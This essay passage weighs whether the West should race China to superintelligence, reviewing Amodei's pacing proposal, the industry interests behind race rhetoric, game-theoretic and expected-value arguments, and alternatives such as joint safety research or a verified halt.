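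By September, Amodei wanted the companies to slow down too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that spending on safety was no longer enough and that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Kumari (2026) lists Amodei's three steps in *AI slow down*: independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democracies, and eventually coordination worldwide. Amodei doesn't want companies to stop training models, and he still wants democracies to stay ahead of China.

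Some American officials have wanted to go much faster. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Politicians in both main parties talk about a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes President Biden saying that America, not China, must lead in AI, and describes a Senate hearing at which the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China.

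The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" on the cover of its AI Action Plan in July 2025. When Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump refused and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

But the United States has not raced consistently. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say that a country races if its main aim in AI is to reach AGI before others. Such a country avoids slowing its own development and tries to slow its competitors'. Washington has done the first fairly consistently, but not the second. According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), the administration annoyed security experts in 2025 by letting Nvidia resume selling some chips to China, and it later allowed the sale of better ones.

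### What the case assumes

Even if the first state to build superintelligence could dominate the world, the case for a Western race needs four more premises:

- A non-Western state is likely to be first if the West doesn't race.
- That state would use its lead to dominate other countries.
- Its rule would be much worse than a Western state's.
- Racing improves the West's chances by more than it adds to the danger.

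China is the only plausible non-Western winner for now, and it has trailed by about seven months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in July 2025 that no AGI race had started. They said that governments were investing fairly little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many companies gave their models away. In October 2026 *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which they wrote with Matthew Rendall, still found none of the secrecy of the nuclear arms race and no clear public sign that China was trying to reach superintelligence first.

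That judgement looks a little out of date, because some Chinese companies now openly pursue self-improving AI. But the chance before 2030 is only about one in ten, so "likely" is still too strong. Supporters of a race can reply that a one in ten chance of a lasting world dictatorship is far too high. This is a good reply, but they then have to show that racing would reduce the chance by enough to be worth its own risks.

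### Who benefits from talk of a race

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy, as saying that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and three colleagues studied how technology companies have used the story, and one of them summarises the findings in *Transformer*.

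In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. The data company Scale AI and the software company Palantir urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large defence contracts, Palantir's worth up to $10 billion. The day after Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump America must win the "AI War". Soon after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres.

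AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* likewise calls the arms-race story a "critical asset" for American AI companies, because it brings them government support. Politicians have also used the story to support opposite policies. The Biden administration used it to justify controls on chip exports, and the Trump administration uses it to argue for deregulation.

Calls to slow down can also serve a company's interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when he proposed slowing that race. Karpf doubts that the AI industry should police itself.

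The companies may still be right about China. Slowing down would cost Anthropic some sales, so self-interest doesn't clearly explain Amodei's proposal. But the companies know more than anyone else about how close superintelligence is, and they profit when governments believe that it is close and that China might get there first. Governments should therefore seek evidence from people who don't sell AI before they pay for a race.

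### Whether a rival would dominate, and how bad that would be

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he says the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei doesn't explain how slightly better models would outweigh factories, energy, alliances and a country's other strengths. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh them, Bauschard asks, why assume the United States would still control it?

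A Chinese government with a decisive advantage might also choose not to use it. Suppose Chinese domination is worth 20 and a powerful China that left others alone is worth 80, on a scale where a controlled Western victory is worth 100. If there is a 75% chance that a dictatorship would disarm its rivals when it safely could, the expected value of a Chinese victory is 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 80, or 35.

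People will disagree about those values. China's government today is far less brutal than Mao's, and a rich world under its rule might be comfortable for most people who stayed out of politics. But some of the government's moderation may depend on having foreign rivals, and it would have none if it dominated the world.

Aschenbrenner values competition because it exposes mistakes, but an American singleton would have no competitors either. His argument is therefore a better case for stopping anyone from dominating the world than for making sure America does. His offer to leave China's government alone would preserve some variety, but the United States would still decide who could build the most powerful technology.

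Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also separate national interest from morality. A government may want to be first for its own security, whatever happens to everyone else. But to claim that the world should want it to be first, the government has to show that its victory would be much better for people in other countries too.

### Whether racing pays

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to argue that racing is not in a country's own interest. They give each outcome a score, and change the scores as they bring in their objections. These are the scores for country A, whose rival is country B:

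| Outcome | According to supporters of racing | With the risks of a race added | With doubts about a decisive advantage added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only A races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only B races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two versions, A does better by racing, whatever B does. In the last version, A gains nothing by racing if B holds back, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

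That is true only in the strict sense that racing is no longer always better for A, though it is still never worse. If B holds back, A gets 3 whether or not it races. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A government that trusted these scores would race if it had any doubt that B would hold back.

Their argument therefore also assumes that A's choice affects B's. If A races, B may conclude that it has to race too. Suppose B holds back 80% of the time when A does, but only 20% of the time when A races. Holding back is then worth 2.4 to A (0.8 × 3), and racing is worth 1.4 (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1). If B had a 50% chance of holding back whatever A did, holding back would be worth 1.5 to A and racing would be worth 2.

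It is hard to know how much influence the United States has over China. After Anthropic released Mythos, Beijing pushed Chinese companies to match it, so American progress seems to affect Chinese policy. But China also wants AI for economic reasons and would keep developing it whatever Washington did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

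They mention another way to change the result. Human extinction may be a good deal worse than a rival's victory. If it is, and a race makes extinction likely enough, A could score lower when both race than when only B does. Holding back would then be best for A even if B raced.

### Whether a slower pace makes AI safer

Supporters of speed have two good arguments. One is that superintelligence might cure diseases, so people could die waiting for it. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the 8 billion alive. But if losing control of superintelligence would kill everyone, a year's delay that cut the risk of losing control by more than 0.75 percentage points would save lives on average, even if superintelligence would have prevented all of that year's deaths.

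The other argument is that researchers need advanced AI, both to study and to assist them, if they are to learn how to control it. If so, slowing development of the most capable systems would also slow safety research. This is partly right, since researchers may learn little about a strong model by testing a weak one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that much safety research is useful only to a developer who can stop. They borrow a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which compares the most capable AI that a developer can handle safely with the most capable AI it has built. Tests can show that a developer's AI is becoming too capable to handle safely, but this doesn't help if the developer carries on. They also calculate that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before the next one replaces it.

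That calculation leaves out the extra money a race would attract. If a race also doubled the number of AI systems doing safety research, each generation of systems would do the same amount of work in half the time. But most of the extra money and computing power would probably go towards making AI more capable. New laws and agreements with rivals also take time, and more money can't speed them up much.

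### An illustrative calculation

A country choosing between pacing and racing must weigh a better chance of being first against a higher risk that somebody loses control of superintelligence. Suppose the West has a 70% chance of being first if it paces and an 80% chance if it races. Suppose also that pacing carries a 15% risk of losing control, whoever is first, and that a controlled Western victory is worth 100 and losing control is worth nothing.

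If a rival's victory is also worth nothing, pacing is worth 0.85 × 0.70 × 100, or 59.5. Racing is worth 80 multiplied by the chance of keeping control, so it is better only if that chance is above 59.5 / 80, or about 74%. This means the risk of losing control has to be below about 26%.

If a rival's victory is worth 50, pacing is worth 0.85 × (70 + 15), or about 72. Racing is worth 90 multiplied by the chance of keeping control, so it is better than pacing only if the risk of losing control is below about 20%.

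| Value of a rival's victory | Racing is better if its risk of losing control is below |
|---|---|
| −100 | 43% |
| 0 | 26% |
| 50 | 20% |
| 100 | 15% |

The first row describes someone who would rather lose control of AI than live under the rival, like the people who said "better dead than Red" during the Cold War. In the last row, it makes no difference who wins, so there is no reason to accept extra risk.

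With a one in four chance of losing control in a close race, racing would be barely worthwhile if a rival's victory were worth nothing, and a mistake if that victory were worth 50. A 5% chance that racing starts a catastrophic war would weaken the case further, lowering the limit in the second row from 26% to about 22%. If racing only made the rival race harder, leaving the West's chance of being first at 70%, it would bring no benefit.

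The best reply is that pacing might not make AI much safer. If pacing cut the risk only from 25% to 22%, racing would be slightly better even if a rival's victory were worth 50. The choice depends heavily on how much a slower pace reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. Racing also helps a country less if it is already well ahead. If racing raised the West's chance of being first only from 85% to 90%, the 26% limit would fall to about 20%.

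### How other countries see it

For people outside both blocs, a Western victory less obviously deserves a score of 100. The United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together have only about an eighth of the world's people. An American singleton would leave nearly everyone living under a supreme authority they couldn't vote out.

Few governments talk publicly about an American singleton, but many already try to avoid depending on either superpower. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) says Washington wants countries to choose quickly between American and Chinese technology. Many have hedged between great powers for decades and will probably continue. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes middle powers that hope AI will lead to a world with several centres of power. Kumari, writing in India, worries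 that other countries will have little say over the rules if the United States and China treat AI mainly as a race.

Some people in allied countries dislike the race too. Aspen Digital's *Strategic Reorientation on AI Competition with China* (2025) reports that participants in a British discussion rejected the idea of a "technology arms race" and suggested working with China on AI safety. In Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, British experts warn that talk of a race could become self-fulfilling. Allies also have reasons to doubt American restraint. In January 2025 Trump, then president-elect, refused to rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark, a NATO ally.

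Suppose India would rather neither country won, so it values an American victory at 60 and a Chinese one at 40. On the assumptions above, it should want the United States to race only if the risk of losing control is below about 18%. An American government that thought a Chinese victory was worthless might accept a risk of 26%. Indians would face the same danger as Americans from an uncontrolled superintelligence but gain less from an American victory.

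### Keeping a lead and spending it on safety

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want the West to stay ahead and use part of its lead to make AI safer. This plan doesn't require the West to trust China or wait for a treaty. But the lead is small. The six-month pause Aschenbrenner has in mind would use up nearly all of a seven-month lead. If the West instead slowed to half speed while China kept going at full speed, the lead would last 14 months.

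A slowdown might set the West back by less than this, because Chinese companies would have less to copy, especially if American ones also kept their newest methods secret. That weakens Leavy's claim that pacing is a gift to China, though it doesn't address theft.

A larger problem is that somebody has to decide to use the lead to slow down for safety. A company that slows down alone may fall behind another American company, so Amodei wants companies in democracies to coordinate. A government could require a slowdown, but Trump has refused to. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that Aschenbrenner assumes the US government would care about safety once it was ahead.

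*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) gives a president a more selfish reason to hold back. A preventive war with a rival of similar strength would be extremely destructive, and showing restraint makes such a war less likely. This argument would apply even to a government that did not care about being fair to China.

But restraint reassures China only if China recognises it as restraint. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology" (quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). This was propaganda, but the complaint has some basis. Under a plan in which America slows down but always stays ahead, China would have to accept second place permanently in a contest that Trump says one side will win outright.

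### A joint project

The United States and China could avoid a race by building superintelligence together. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* discusses proposals for an international monopoly on advanced AI research, modelled on the Baruch Plan, and notes that they face some of the same obstacles. The partners would have to agree on who gave the system orders. Either could leave with what it had learned and finish the work alone, so a joint project might bring both countries closer to superintelligence without making them trust each other.

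Joint safety research would be a more modest step. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. America was safer if no Soviet officer could start a war on his own. In the same way, no country gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. Even without an agreement, one government could publish good alignment methods and expect others to adopt them.

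This idea also has a drawback, because methods that make AI follow its owner's intentions would help a dictator build loyal AI police and soldiers. They could also help his laboratories make better products, since customers want AI that does what they ask. Methods that greatly reduced the risk of losing control of AI would probably still be worth sharing, because a system that escaped from a Chinese laboratory could harm everyone.

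### A verified halt

Under a verified halt, no one would build superintelligence until governments agreed it was safe, and inspectors would check for cheating. If it worked, this would remove more of the danger than the other plans. Aschenbrenner objects that a country could break out of the agreement and reach superintelligence before others responded. This objection is strongest if the halt begins when AI is already close to superintelligence. If it began earlier, a cheating country would have further to go, so inspectors would have more time to notice.

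A halt would preserve America's lead in models, which China might resent, but China could use the time to build better chip factories. China might therefore prefer a longer halt than the United States would. These differences make an agreement harder to reach, but they also give each country something to bargain with.

Better algorithms will gradually reduce the computing power that superintelligence requires, and inspectors who can find a giant data centre might miss a much smaller one. They would also have to watch countries other than the United States and China. A 2020 survey counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. Most were probably nowhere near AGI, but a decades-long halt would have to cover many such projects or stop algorithms from improving. A halt of a few years seems much more practical, and it would give safety researchers far more time than the seven months that the United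 States could gain by using up its whole lead.
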